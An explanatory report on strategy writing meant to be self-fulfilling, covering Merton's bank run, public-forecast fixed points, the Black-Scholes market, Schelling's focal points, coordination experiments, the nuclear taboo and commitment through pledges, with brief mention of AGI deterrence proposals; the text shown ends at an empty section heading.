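# Strategy writing meant to be self-fulfilling, from Schelling's focal points to AGI deterrence proposals

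## What does it mean for strategy writing to be self-fulfilling?

Unlike a weather forecast, a published military doctrine can change what it describes, because the ministers and generals it describes can read it, and so can their opponents. Suppose a government announces that it will answer any invasion of an ally with nuclear weapons. If a rival believes this and doesn't invade, the announcement has helped bring about a peace in which the threat is never tested.

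Strategy writing includes official announcements of that sort and the books, papers and essays in which analysts outside government argue about how states use force and threats. Much of it concerns deterrence, which means preventing an act by convincing the other side that it would fail or that the consequences would be too severe. The best-known example is mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which each nuclear power can destroy the other even after being struck first. A state's declaratory doctrine is what it says in public about when and how it would use its weapons, and it may differ a good deal from the state's actual war plans. Since 2024, a similar literature has appeared on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most intellectual work, and superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds them. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a 2025 proposal, takes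 its name and much of its form from MAD.

This report uses two terms from game theory, the mathematics of choices that depend on one another. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no party gains by changing only its own choice. Driving on the right is an equilibrium because a driver who switches to the left while everyone else stays on the right gains nothing and risks a collision. Common knowledge is something that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone knows, and so on. If a manager tells ten employees the same secret one by one, all ten know it, but none can be sure that the others do. If the manager announces it to all ten in one room, it becomes common knowledge. Publishing a doctrine is like making the announcement in the room, which is one reason a published doctrine may have effects that a secret memorandum with the same wording cannot.

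### The bank run

The sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the idea its name and its standard example in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). In his parable, set in 1932, the Last National Bank is solvent and a large part of its resources is liquid, but a false rumour of insolvency spreads. Depositors queue to withdraw their savings, the growing queue alarms more depositors, and the run makes the bank insolvent, as the rumour had claimed.

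Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false account of a situation that evokes new behaviour, which makes the account come true. By contrast, predicting the return of Halley's comet does not influence its orbit. He applied the idea mainly to racial prejudice in America, but also to two nations that come to believe war between them is inevitable. Each meets the other's "offensive" moves with "defensive" ones of its own, stockpiles grow, and the expectation of war helps to cause it. In a footnote he mentioned the opposite case, the "suicidal prophecy", which changes behaviour so that the predicted event fails to happen. Publishing a text can have either effect, so publication can be self-fulfilling or self-defeating.

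The depositors may all be acting sensibly. A bank that has lent out most of its deposits cannot repay everybody on the same day, so a depositor who expects the others to withdraw does well to withdraw first, while one who expects them to leave their money in does well to leave theirs in too. Calm and a bank run are both equilibria, and the rumour moves the town from calm to a run.

Merton also saw that the success of a self-fulfilling prophecy is poor evidence that it was right. The man who spread the rumour can point to the closed bank as proof that he was right. To tell whether the belief caused the outcome, one has to see what happens when the belief is withdrawn, and Merton had such a test for one of his cases. White unionists kept Black workers out of their unions, saying that Black workers broke strikes. Where unions did admit them, Black strikebreaking virtually disappeared, which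 suggests that exclusion had produced it. Strategists seldom get such a clean test, since nobody withdraws a nuclear doctrine in some places and keeps it in others to compare the results.

### When a public forecast can be right

Merton's examples raised a problem for social science in general. If people react to forecasts, publishing a forecast may always change the outcome it predicts. Two 1954 papers argued that a correct public forecast is still possible. One was *The Predictability of Social Events*, by the economists Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and the other was Herbert Simon's paper on how election polls affect elections. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, restates the argument concisely.

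Write p for the published forecast and R(p) for what happens once the forecaster has published p. The forecast is correct when

p = R(p).

Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point of R. Both papers relied on Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, but for a single quantity between 0 and 1, a graph is enough. The outcome R(p) also lies between 0 and 1, so the curve of R starts at or above the diagonal where outcome equals forecast, and ends at or below it. If the curve has no breaks, it must meet the diagonal somewhere, and a forecast at any such point comes true.

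Suppose 90 per cent of a town's drivers plan to take the coast road on a holiday, but a forecast of heavy traffic puts some of them off. If a forecaster publishes p as the share who will take the road, the share who actually do is R(p) = 0.9 − 0.8p. His honest private estimate is 0.9, which would have been correct if he had kept it to himself, but publishing it lowers the share to 0.9 − 0.72 = 0.18. The only forecast that will prove correct is the solution to p = 0.9 − 0.8p, which is 0.5. If he instead publishes each holiday's outcome as the forecast for the next, the outcomes are 0.18, then about 0.76, then about 0.30. They approach 0.5 from alternate sides, with each forecast error four-fifths the size of the one before.

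The picture changes when people want to do what others do. Go back to the bank and let p be the forecast share of depositors who will withdraw. An S-shaped curve suits this case, flat at the ends and steep in the middle. One that serves is

R(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.5)(p − 0.9),

which meets the diagonal at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. A newspaper that publishes 0.4 sees about 0.38 of depositors withdraw. If it publishes the new figure the next day it sees 0.35, then 0.32, and the series sinks towards 0.1, an ordinary day's business. A newspaper that starts at 0.6 sees 0.62, 0.65, 0.68, and the series climbs towards 0.9, a run. The middle value, 0.5, is a correct forecast too, though a useless one, since the smallest slip to either side sets the depositors moving away from it.

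So in the second case one bank, with one set of books, has three correct public forecasts. Nothing in the vaults selects among them. What the depositors read and expect does, and an author who is widely believed can have some say in which outcome they get. (Why people settle on one outcome when several would hold is the problem of focal points, which Thomas Schelling made famous.)

Palacio-Vera calls people who act against what they expect others to do "hermits" and people who act in line with it "trackers". He likens the hermits' situation to the game of Chicken and the trackers' to the Assurance Game, in which each player will cooperate if confident that the other will. In his analysis, a public forecast among trackers can come true even where no correct private forecast was available, and the main obstacle is getting people to believe the forecaster. Where there are many hermits, the forecaster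 has to get the underlying facts right.

Both patterns occur between states. Two governments are like the trackers if each would rather not build a costly weapon but will build it if the other does. A widely read prediction that both will abstain could help both to abstain. Two governments in a crisis are like the hermits if each is ready to press on when it expects the other to yield. If each is told that the other will back down, neither does. A strategist who hopes to write a self-fulfilling doctrine therefore needs the first kind of situation, or needs to persuade readers that they are in it.

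The 1954 results show that a correct forecast exists, but to find it the forecaster must know R, which includes knowing how far the public will believe him. Palacio-Vera thinks this is so hard that public forecasters may never learn the right figure. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, used a richer model of an economy under uncertainty and found that a correct public prediction may not exist, even in well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster draws on a very narrow class of data.

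A more serious difficulty for strategy is that the graph argument needs a curve without breaks. That is a fair approximation for thousands of drivers but a bad one for two governments, each of which either attacks or does not. If a reader always does the opposite of the forecast, he holds back when it is "attack" and attacks when it is "no attack", so neither forecast can be right. The forecaster can give a probability instead, which restores the unbroken curve, but a single crisis ends in war or in peace and so cannot confirm a forecast of 0.5.

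### A model that changed its market, for a while

The best-documented attempt to show a theory making itself true comes from finance. A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a set price on or before a set date. In 1973 the economists Fischer Black and Myron Scholes published a formula for what such an option should cost, and in April of that year the first modern options exchange opened in Chicago. According to MacKenzie and Bamford's *Counterperformativity*, prices on the opening day were 30 to 40 per cent above the formula's. A trader who had arranged to get theoretical prices from Scholes rang him in a panic and said the model was a joke. Scholes checked and told him that the model was right, so the options were overpriced and there was money to be made by selling them. Prices soon fell towards the model's level.

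MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a market, performing theory*, argued that the Black–Scholes model of option prices succeeded because markets changed to fit its assumptions and because traders used it, not because it had discovered existing price patterns. The model can be used to calculate, from an option's market price, the volatility (the size of the share's price swings) that would produce that price. According to the model, every option on the same share should imply the same volatility. Black sold traders sheets of theoretical prices, with instructions for finding two options on one share that implied different volatilities, then buying the one with the lower volatility and selling the one with the higher. Such trades shrink the differences that the model rules out, and early statistical tests then found few of them.

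The model stopped fitting option prices on 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index fell 22.6 per cent in a day. Many institutions had bought "portfolio insurance", a technique derived from the model, which required them to sell more as prices fell. If their selling deepened the crash, then using the model helped cause a price movement that the model treated as almost impossible. Option prices have not implied uniform volatilities since.

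In *An Engine, Not a Camera*, the sociologist Donald MacKenzie (2006) built a classification from this history. He calls economics "performative" when it takes part in the economy it analyses. At the weakest level, people merely use a theory. At the next, their use of it makes a difference. At the strongest, which he names "Barnesian" after the sociologist Barry Barnes, using the theory makes the world more like the theory. He calls the reverse, in which using the theory makes the world less like it, "counterperformativity". The scheme applies fairly well to doctrine. Officials may quote a strategist without acting any differently, act differently in ways he never described, come to behave as he wrote, or try to follow him and in doing so destroy the conditions his doctrine depended on.

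MacKenzie argues that not just any formula would have worked. If Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake and published prices twice as high, traders who relied on those prices would have lost money to those who did not, and the formula would soon have fallen out of use. This is the equilibrium requirement again, applied to a market. A text can establish a lasting pattern of behavior only if nobody gains by breaking it once they expect others to follow it.

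Other scholars doubt that even this much happened. Mixon (2009) compared option prices from before the model with modern ones and found the patterns qualitatively alike. Price levels did move much closer to the model's, but an important part of that change was evident as soon as the exchange opened. Brisset (2017), in *On Performativity*, holds that the model never became self-fulfilling and takes the 1987 crash as proof. MacKenzie and Bamford themselves grant that nobody can separate the effect of the formula from that of a new exchange on which professionals competed, and they present the story about volatility as a hypothesis. It is plausible, since it traces a path from the sheets to the trades to the prices. But experts still disagree about this market, even with records of thousands of transactions. Nuclear crises are few and their records partly secret, so claims that a doctrine made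 itself true will usually rest on weaker evidence.

### Describing, recommending, and making true by saying

Someone who writes "States will sabotage any rival that comes close to superintelligence" may be describing what governments intend and can do, in which case she is right or wrong on the day she writes. She may be recommending that governments behave this way, whether or not any of them plans to. Or she may hope to make the sentence true by writing it, because enough officials will read it, expect others to act on it, and act accordingly. MacKenzie quotes Milton Friedman's division of economics into the study of "what is" and the study of "what ought to be", and this third aim fits neither category.

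The phrase "by saying it" describes an effect of the words rather than an act the words perform. The philosopher J. L. Austin coined "performative" for utterances that are themselves the act, as when saying "I promise" in the right circumstances is promising. Mäki (2013), in *Performativity*, objects that MacKenzie stretched the word to cover something quite different, and illustrates the difference with Austin's own example. In saying that I will shoot you, I threaten you, and by saying it I may also alarm you. The words are the threat, while the alarm is an effect that may or may not follow. MacKenzie and Bamford accept the point and describe what they study as causal effects.

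In strategy, this distinction separates governments from essayists. A government that announces it will shoot down any aircraft crossing a certain line has made a threat, whatever the other side's pilots do next. A professor who publishes the same sentence has not made a threat, because he doesn't control any air defences. He can only influence the beliefs of people who do. Deterrence is an effect on the other side, so neither the government nor the professor can produce it by words alone.

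One text can have all three aims, often for a practical reason. A reader who will act only if others act needs to know what the others will do, and being told that everybody ought to act gives him little help. An author with a recommendation therefore has a motive to phrase it as a description. She may also sincerely believe that the doctrine is already half in force, that states have the means and some of the will, and that a clear statement would supply the rest. She doesn't always have to hide her hope that the description will make itself true. "From Monday, everyone drives on the right" works as an open attempt to do this because each driver gains by going along. But where readers could profit by doing otherwise, admitting that the description is partly a wish gives them grounds to discount it.

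A doctrine's wording seldom shows which of these aims its author had, and neither does its outcome. In Merton's example, the bank fails although nobody planned it. A forecast may come true because its author read the situation correctly, not because it was published, and an author who wanted to shape events may have had no readers in a position to act on the work. Evidence of intent has to come from what the author wrote or said about the purpose of publishing, whether in a preface, an interview, a letter, or a passage in the text about what readers should come to expect of one another. Whether publication had the intended effect is a separate question, and the evidence for it is what readers did.

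## How can a published idea decide which outcome rivals settle on?

When a town could either stay calm or have a bank run, the bank's accounts don't determine which outcome people expect. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the economist Thomas Schelling (1980) addressed this kind of problem with the idea of a focal point, an outcome that people expect each other to choose because it stands out, even without an agreement. If a published idea can make one outcome stand out, it may affect what rivals do without changing anything else about their situation.

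### Meeting without a plan

Schelling gave an informal group of respondents puzzles in which two partners, unable to consult each other, would win only by giving the same answer. When the choice was heads or tails, 36 people chose heads and 6 chose tails. Two people drawn at random from that group would match about three times in four, compared with half the time if they tossed coins. In another puzzle, they had to meet somebody in New York City on a given day with no place or hour arranged. More than half chose Grand Central Station, and nearly everybody chose noon.

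Noon is no better than eleven o'clock for meeting people, but each respondent chose it because he expected his partner, reasoning the same way about him, to choose it. Grand Central had a more local appeal because the respondents lived in New Haven, whose trains to New York arrive there. Visitors from elsewhere might have thought of Times Square.

In an interview with the Richmond Fed, Schelling described a cross-country trip on which he and his friends lost each other in a city. They spent an afternoon each working out, without discussing it, where to meet if it happened again, and that evening they found they had all picked the same place. They had looked for somewhere that every city has exactly one of, that any policeman could point out and that public transport reached, which left the town hall, the main police station and the main post office. The post office stood out to them, though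 it would not have to a stranger, because they had all given their mothers a list of cities where they would collect mail.

Unlike friends trying to find each other, rivals disagree about where to meet. Schelling changed the coin puzzle to allow for this. If both partners said heads, one got three dollars and the other two. If both said tails, the amounts were reversed, and if they differed, they still got nothing. Sixteen of the 22 people who would get more from heads chose it, and so did 15 of the 22 who would get less. If everyone had held out for three dollars, every pair would have differed and won nothing.

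Schelling wanted strategists to see conflict and common interest as parts of one situation. In his preface to the 1980 edition of *The Strategy of Conflict*, he recalled a scholar of nuclear strategy who admitted he had thought the two were separable until he read the book.

Governments can also talk to each other, unlike the partners in Schelling's examples, but he argued that focal points still matter. According to *Focal points in experimental bargaining games*, a review of the research, he thought that open bargaining must at some last moment become a silent game, in which each side decides whether to give way without knowing what the other will do.

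### Holding back or racing

Suppose two governments must each decide whether to race for a dangerous technology or hold back. The numbers below measure how good each outcome is for each government, with the row government's payoff first.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Race** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both governments hold back, each gets 4, and one that switches to racing gets 3. If both race, each gets 2, and one that stops gets 0. Neither gains by switching alone in either case, so both outcomes are equilibria. Both governments prefer the one in which they hold back, but they may fail to reach it because a government that holds back alone gets 0, while one that races gets at least 2 whatever the other does.

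Let q be the chance, in one government's estimate, that the other will hold back. Holding back is then worth 4q on average. Racing is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), which is q + 2. Holding back is better when

4q > q + 2, that is, when q > 2/3.

Two-thirds plays the same role here as the middle value in the bank example, because expectations on either side of it reinforce themselves. A government that puts q at 0.5 expects 2 from holding back and 2.5 from racing, so it races. If it reads something that raises q to 0.75, it expects 3 from holding back and 2.75 from racing, so it holds back. A text that raises q from 0.2 to 0.5 changes its reader's opinion more but doesn't change the decision. Reassuring a government already at 0.9 doesn't change its decision either.

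Suppose each government thinks its rival will certainly hold back if convinced by the text, and will hold back with probability 0.4 if not. If s is the chance that the text has convinced the rival, the chance that the rival holds back is q = 0.4 + 0.6s, which exceeds the required two-thirds when s is above 4/9. Each government therefore has to believe there is a nearly even chance that the text has convinced its rival. Even if both governments admire the text, it won't work if each believes that only its own officials do.

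The result depends on t, the payoff to a lone racer. If the other payoffs stay the same, a government does better by holding back only when q, the probability that its rival will hold back, is above 2/(6 − t). That threshold is two-thirds when t is 3 and 0.8 when t is 3.5. When t is 4, even a government certain that its rival will hold back is merely indifferent. When t is 5, that government gets 5 by racing and 4 by holding back, so racing is better whatever the probability. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and its only equilibrium is for both to race, although both would be better off if neither did.

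No publication can make joint restraint a focal point in that game, because a focal point has to be an equilibrium. Joint restraint can become one only if someone changes what the governments stand to gain, or what they think they stand to gain. An author might convince a government that the payoff for racing alone is really 3, not 5, because a lone racer would lose control of what it built. That would be ordinary persuasion, which depends on the merits of the argument. Threats can also change the payoffs, and Mutual Assured AI Malfunction relies on sabotage to do this.

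Doubt about the rival's payoffs can also lead both governments to race. Suppose that each government's own payoff for racing alone is 3, but it suspects that the other's is 5. A rival with a payoff of 5 would race whatever anyone published. If a government puts the chance of facing such a rival at more than a third, its q can't reach two-thirds, and it will race even though both would have been content to hold back. An author can therefore hope to coordinate two governments only if each is already fairly sure that the other is open to coordination.

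### What players do in the laboratory

Schelling's counts came from casual questions, and economists have since run controlled versions. Mehta, Starmer and Sugden (1994), in *The Nature of Salience*, put the same open questions to two groups of students. The first group simply answered, while members of the second earned money when their answers matched those of a partner they could not consult. Asked to name any day of the year, about 6 per cent of the first group chose 25 December, compared with about 44 per cent of the second. Asked to name a colour, the first group most often chose blue and the second red. The second group were thinking about what a partner would find obvious, rather than simply giving their favourites.

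In those games the players had no reason to disagree. *The Power of Focal Points Is Limited* (Crawford, Gneezy and Rottenstreich, 2008) tested what happens when they have a small one. People in Chicago were asked to imagine choosing between the Sears Tower and the much less famous AT&T Building, with a reward if a partner chose the same one. When both partners stood to get 100 dollars at either building, about nine in ten chose the Sears Tower. When one partner stood to get 101 dollars at the Sears Tower and the other 101 at the AT&T Building, with the other payoffs still at 100, only about six in ten chose the Sears Tower, in either role. At that rate two partners pick the same building little more than half the time, about as often as if they had tossed coins.

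Nobody would knowingly give up a good chance of 100 dollars for a slim chance of 101, so the extra dollar seems to have changed how the players thought about the problem. With equal payoffs, they look for what is obvious to both, but with unequal ones they start guessing whether the other will hold out for the extra dollar, and whether the other is guessing the same about them. Larger rewards may not solve this. Parravano and Poulsen (2015) found that raising the stakes made players more likely to settle on the prominent label when payoffs were equal but made no difference when they were unequal.

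This suggests that fame alone may not be enough to make rivals settle on an outcome. But a public recommendation is a stronger cue than a label on a building, and recommendations have done better. *Testing the Focal Point Theory of Legal Compliance* (McAdams and Nadler, 2003) examined whether law affects behaviour partly by pointing to an outcome, apart from any punishment. In the experiment, 95 students played a game known as Hawk/Dove or Chicken. Two players who both chose Dove, the passive option, got a dollar each. If one chose Hawk, the aggressive option, and the other chose Dove, the Hawk got two dollars and the Dove nothing. Two Hawks lost a dollar each. Each student played about nine rounds, each against a different anonymous opponent.

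Hawk/Dove has two equilibria in fixed choices. In each, one player plays Hawk and the other plays Dove, and both players want to be the Hawk. In some sessions the experimenter spun a spinner in full view before each round to indicate which role should play Hawk. In others a student leader wrote the recommendation on the blackboard. The experimenters chose some leaders at random and others for scoring well on a quiz about a recent election. They had secretly told the leaders what to write and paid them according to how many pairs complied. Everyone was told they could ignore the message.

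With no message, students chose the option that the message would have recommended 51 per cent of the time. This rose to 65 per cent with the spinner, 74 per cent with a randomly chosen leader and 76 per cent with a quiz-winning leader, though the difference between the two kinds of leader was too small to detect. Students were less willing to follow advice to play Hawk than advice to play Dove, but messages raised compliance with both.

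A player told to play Dove has a reason to comply, because he gets nothing if he does but loses a dollar if he plays Hawk against an opponent who follows the message. Before the spin, both players benefit from having a spinner, since they average a dollar each if both obey it and 50 cents each if both choose at random. Many students may have understood this, because they rated Hawk as fair when the message had recommended it and much less fair when it hadn't.

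When about 75 per cent of individuals comply, both members of a pair follow the message on the blackboard a little over half the time, compared with about a quarter when there is no message. That is a large improvement, but it is too unreliable for two states to entrust their survival to. In later experiments on recommendations, players were more willing to disobey unfavourable advice when the payoffs were more unequal or when they lost less by disobeying.

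The hold-back-or-race game should be easier, since both players prefer the same equilibrium. McAdams and Nadler describe a close equivalent, which Bohnet and Cooter ran in 2001. Many of their groups failed to reach the outcome that was best for everyone. The experimenters then raised the payoff for the safer, worse choice by 20 cents and announced a 10 per cent risk of a 200-cent punishment for anyone who made it. Its expected payoff was unchanged, yet significantly more people made the better choice. The announcement may have made that choice stand out. But subjects who disliked risk would have avoided the punishment anyway, and the word "punished" may have suggested what the experimenters wanted.

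In another experiment they review, from 2002, Tyran and Feld had groups of three decide how much to contribute to a shared fund, where each member always earned more by withholding. A penalty for withholding, too small to change that, tripled contributions when the group had voted for it, but not when the experimenters imposed it. Members who vote for a rule give the others a hint that they mean to comply. Readers of an outsider's essay get no such hint about what either government means to do, unless officials take up the essay's ideas.

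These games differ considerably from international politics. The students knew every payoff, their own and their opponents', while governments usually have to guess. They heard one message from one source, while officials read many strategists who recommend incompatible things. They played for small sums, mostly against strangers they faced only once, so they couldn't build a reputation or retaliate for an earlier round. They also lived in the same place and had similar schooling, and the post office on Schelling's trip shows how much a focal point can depend on such shared background. Real crises may be harder than the laboratory in all these ways except repeated play, since rivals who deal with each other for decades have a chance to learn what the other treats as obvious. Still, the experiments show that a message can influence people whose interests partly conflict, even when they know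 a spinner chose it.

*Coordinating in the Shadow of the Law* argues that when parties have some common reason to coordinate, a law describing a behaviour tends to create self-fulfilling expectations that it will occur. A self-fulfilling doctrine can be described in almost the same words.

### Why both sides must know that both have read it

McAdams and Nadler kept the spinner in view of everyone and read the instructions aloud, so each player knew what the others had heard. The hold-back-or-race game shows why this matters. Suppose a mediator privately sends both governments a proposal to hold back, and a government that has not seen it will race. Government A receives it and learns that B has too. But A believes that B sees only a 50% chance that A received it. At those odds, B would expect a payoff of 2 from holding back and 2.5 from racing, so A predicts that B will race, and A races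 as well. The proposal fails even though both governments have read it and A knows that B has.

If the mediator had printed the proposal in a newspaper that both governments read and knew the other read, A would have had no such worry. In this game, it is enough for each government to think it more than two-thirds likely that the other has seen the proposal, that the other thinks the same about it, and so on through each step. This is a looser form of common knowledge, and publication is the easiest way to produce it.

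*Rational Ritual* (Chwe, 2003) argues that a public ceremony, such as a coronation or a parade, informs each spectator and also shows them that the rest of the crowd is being informed. The book extends this argument to newspapers and advertising, whose audiences never assemble. Apple, for example, launched the Macintosh in 1984 with a commercial during the Super Bowl, the most-watched broadcast in the United States. A new kind of computer is worth more to each buyer if many others buy it, and viewers could be confident that millions of others had seen the same commercial. Mailing the film privately to the same households would have conveyed the same facts about the machine, but given each household much less reason to expect that others would buy it.

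Private messages can work, however. In an experiment by Schotter and Sopher that McAdams and Nadler also review, each player in a game with conflicting interests received private advice from the previous person in the same role, who earned more if the new player did well. The advice strongly influenced players even though it was not common knowledge. Perhaps they trusted it because the adviser had a stake in the result. Governments may likewise do better with a private message from a trusted go-between than with an article, if each already has good reason to believe the other has received the same message.

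Publishing an idea also doesn't always make it common knowledge. An essay in a specialist journal may reach both defence ministries without either knowing that the other has seen it. The essay comes closer to being common knowledge once officials on each side cite it in public, because each side can then see that the other has read it.

### The line between nuclear and conventional weapons

Schelling's major example of a focal point in strategy was the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. He treated it as a convention in an appendix on limited war in *The Strategy of Conflict*, and returned to it in his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years* (2005). There he notes that "conventional" can mean ordinary, but can also describe something that arises as if by agreement. He argues that nuclear weapons are different by convention in this second sense, and that much of their uniqueness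 comes from people perceiving them as unique.

By the end of the 1950s, engineers could build nuclear weapons less powerful than the largest conventional bombs, so destructiveness alone couldn't justify treating all nuclear weapons differently. A military planner could reasonably ask what was so terrible about using a small nuclear depth charge against a submarine far out at sea. According to Schelling, some people thought the difference between nuclear and conventional weapons too basic to need an argument. Others argued from bargaining that once armies had used any nuclear weapon, they would find no natural place to stop. Both sides can recognise a limit of zero without discussing it, but a limit of three small weapons is hardly more obvious than a limit of four.

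Schelling found similar lines elsewhere. During the Korean War, the United States didn't bomb airfields in China, and Chinese aircraft based in Manchuria touched their wheels down on North Korean airstrips on their way to attack American targets. Touching down had no military value of its own, but it kept to a rule that sorties had to start from North Korea.

People have also given up useful things to keep the nuclear line clear. In the 1970s, opponents of the neutron bomb, a small weapon that kills by radiation with comparatively little blast, argued that it would blur the line because commanders would be tempted to use it where they would never use other nuclear weapons. American arms controllers unanimously dismissed a proposal to generate electricity by setting off tiny thermonuclear bombs in underground caverns. As far as Schelling could tell, they held that even a useful thermonuclear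 explosion was bad and that people should keep thinking so.

Some officials wanted to erase the line between nuclear and conventional weapons. John Foster Dulles, Eisenhower's secretary of state, told the National Security Council in February 1953 that the government should break down what he called a false distinction. In October he spoke of the need to remove "the taboo" on using nuclear weapons. Weeks later Eisenhower approved a policy paper saying that the United States would consider them as available as other munitions, and in 1954 American officials told a restricted NATO meeting that they must be treated as having become conventional. In March 1955, Eisenhower said publicly that he saw no reason not to use them on strictly military targets, as one would use a bullet.

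None of this made nuclear weapons ordinary. "Taboos are not easily dispelled by pronouncing them extinct," Schelling writes, and he adds that a tacit convention can be harder to destroy than a written one because it exists in people's minds. Of the statements he lists, only Eisenhower's was public, so most of the campaign could not have changed what the world expected. People could also see that the United States was still not using the weapons, which contradicted the declarations. Dulles seems to have understood that he needed an event to change expectations. Schelling, drawing on the historian McGeorge Bundy, says that Dulles and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff saw the 1954 siege of the French at Dien Bien Phu partly as a chance to make the use of atomic bombs internationally acceptable.

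In September 1964, President Lyndon Johnson took the opposite position from Dulles, saying, "There is no such thing as a conventional nuclear weapon." He pointed to 19 "peril-filled years" in which no nation had used one against another. Schelling was particularly struck by the 19 years, which Johnson was treating as an investment that any use would destroy. Johnson was publicly describing a convention that people could already observe, which is much easier than persuading them to abandon one, as Dulles had tried to do. Johnson's approach resembles pointing out Grand Central to people who already take the train there.

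The Soviet Union's behaviour suggests that the convention did not depend on both sides endorsing it. Throughout the 1960s, Soviet officials denied that a war in Europe could stay non-nuclear. Meanwhile the Soviet armed forces spent heavily on aircraft able to deliver conventional bombs there, which made no sense if any war was bound to turn nuclear. Schelling calls this a form of arms control that one party refused to admit it was practising. He considers the spending better evidence of what Moscow expected than its doctrine was. The same comparison of spending with doctrine applies to any claim that two rivals have converged on an idea.

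It is harder to say how much the convention explains. Schelling attributes the absence of nuclear war between the superpowers to fear of retaliation. His evidence for an inhibition comes from wars against opponents without nuclear weapons, including the American war in Vietnam and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. He doesn't recall that the American government was much influenced in Korea by a wish to start a tradition of non-use. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald, who has studied the nuclear taboo at length, thinks it involves moral revulsion as well as convention. Schelling says nobody knows whether the tradition would have recovered if Truman had used nuclear weapons in Korea. The horror might have strengthened it, or the weapons might have come to look like effective instruments of war.

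Schelling meant his Nobel lecture to affect what it describes. He tells his audience that an inhibition against using nuclear weapons exists, calls it an asset to be treasured, and warns that governments will weaken it if they advertise their readiness to use the weapons. He also argued that if nearly 200 nations ratified the treaty banning nuclear tests, they would show each other that they regarded nuclear weapons as different from other weapons. He thought this was a stronger reason for the treaty than anything to do with testing. The United States Senate had rejected the treaty in 1999, and Schelling said he had never heard either side of that debate raise the point.

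## How does a published threat bind the side that makes it?

In some versions of the hold-back-or-race game, racing alone was so advantageous that no publication could make joint restraint last. A government could change this by threatening to punish a rival that races. But punishing a powerful rival usually hurts the punisher too, and a rival who knows this has reason to ignore the threat. Schelling's theory of commitment explains how to make others believe a threat that one would rather not carry out.

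In 1954 Dulles announced a policy of "massive retaliation", under which the United States would answer even minor aggression against its allies with general nuclear war. Because the Soviet Union could strike back, a president who faced such aggression would have to choose between suicide and surrender, and Soviet leaders could guess that he would prefer surrender. The political scientist Dan Reiter (2025), in the *Introduction* to a book on such commitments, describes how Schelling found an answer to this problem in the economics of buyers and sellers, who also have reason to bluff.

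### Giving up one's own options

Schelling used the term "strategic move" for an act that influences a rival's choice by changing what the rival expects one to do. Often this means limiting one's own later choices. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. If one of them throws his steering wheel out of the window, he can no longer swerve, and the other must swerve or crash. Having fewer options helps the first driver, but only if the other sees him throw out the wheel. If both throw out their wheels at once, they crash.

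Governments can seldom remove an option so completely. More often they keep it but make it damaging to use. A government that promises in public to defend an ally stakes its reputation, because breaking that promise would make its other promises less believable. Schelling, who developed these ideas further in *Arms and Influence* (1966), saw America's alliances this way. The small American garrison in West Berlin could not have stopped the Soviet army, but a president would have found it hard to stay out of a war in which Soviet troops had killed American soldiers.

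Even so, a leader might prefer any humiliation to nuclear war. Schelling's solution was what he called the threat that leaves something to chance. Suppose each of two governments would lose 100 in a nuclear war, while giving way in their dispute would mean a loss of 4 for the first and 1 for the second. Neither would deliberately start a nuclear war to avoid giving way. But the first could move its forces so close to the other's that there was a 2 per cent chance of an accidental war, which is an average loss of 2 for each side. The first government would rather accept that risk than give way, and the second would rather give way. A government can therefore believably threaten to risk a war that it could not believably threaten to start. If many governments do this, some will end up in accidental wars.

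### What a pledge costs

Suppose a rival is thinking of seizing an ally's territory. If it does, the ally's protector loses 4 by yielding or 6 by going to war. The protector would yield, so its threat to fight is empty, and a rival who knows these losses will seize the territory. The protector's leader can try to change this by publicly pledging to fight or by spending money on preparations. The table shows what follows if the rival seizes the territory anyway.

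| | Cost of yielding | Cost of war | What the protector does | What it pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No pledge** | 4 | 6 | Yields | 4 |
| **Weak pledge, adding 1 to the cost of yielding** | 5 | 6 | Yields | 5 |
| **Strong pledge, adding 3 to the cost of yielding** | 7 | 6 | Fights | 6 |
| **No pledge, but 3 already spent** | 7 | 9 | Yields | 7 |

The strong pledge commits the protector to fight. If the rival stays away, the protector loses nothing. If the rival attacks anyway, the protector loses 6 when it could have lost 4. If the rival would certainly have attacked without the pledge, the pledge is worth making when it has more than a one-in-three chance of deterring him, since 6 × 2/3 = 4. If the rival had only an even chance of attacking, the protector's expected loss without a pledge is 2, so the pledge has to bring the chance of attack below one in three. The weak pledge is the worst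 wording, because the leader loses some reputation without being bound to fight.

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, called the pledge an example of tying hands, which creates a penalty the leader suffers only if he fails to follow through. He used the term "audience costs" for the part of that penalty that comes from domestic politics. Sinking costs means spending in advance, as when a government mobilises troops. In the last row of the table, the protector has spent 3 on preparations that do not help it win, and it still prefers yielding over going to war by the same margin as before.

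A rival can still learn from sunk costs what kind of state he faces. Suppose he doesn't know whether the protector would lose 4 or 8 by yielding. A protector that would lose 8 is willing to fight, and would spend up to 6 to avoid the war. One that would lose 4 would spend at most 4 to avoid having to yield. Either would spend 3, but only the one willing to fight would spend 5. The protector loses that 5 even if the rival never meant to attack, whereas it loses nothing on a successful pledge. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either method, and they do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, although tying their hands creates a greater risk of war.

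Real military measures often have both effects. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Slantchev (2005) points out that a government has to pay for mobilisation whatever happens, but mobilising also makes it more likely to win if war comes. Mobilisation that costs 1 and reduces the cost of war from 6 to 3 would make the protector in the example willing to fight even without a pledge. When Slantchev modelled both effects together, bluffing became possible again.

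A doctrine is easy to publish, so nearly all its force comes from what the government would lose by contradicting it, which can be very little. Voice of America counted 135 Russian nuclear threats between February 2022 and the end of 2024. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), most were frightening allusions or symbolic gestures, with no change in the readiness of Russia's nuclear forces. The exception came in late September and early October 2022, when public and secret evidence indicated that Russian military leaders were preparing for possible nuclear use. A rival judging by the words alone would have had trouble telling that episode from the others.

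### The commitment trap

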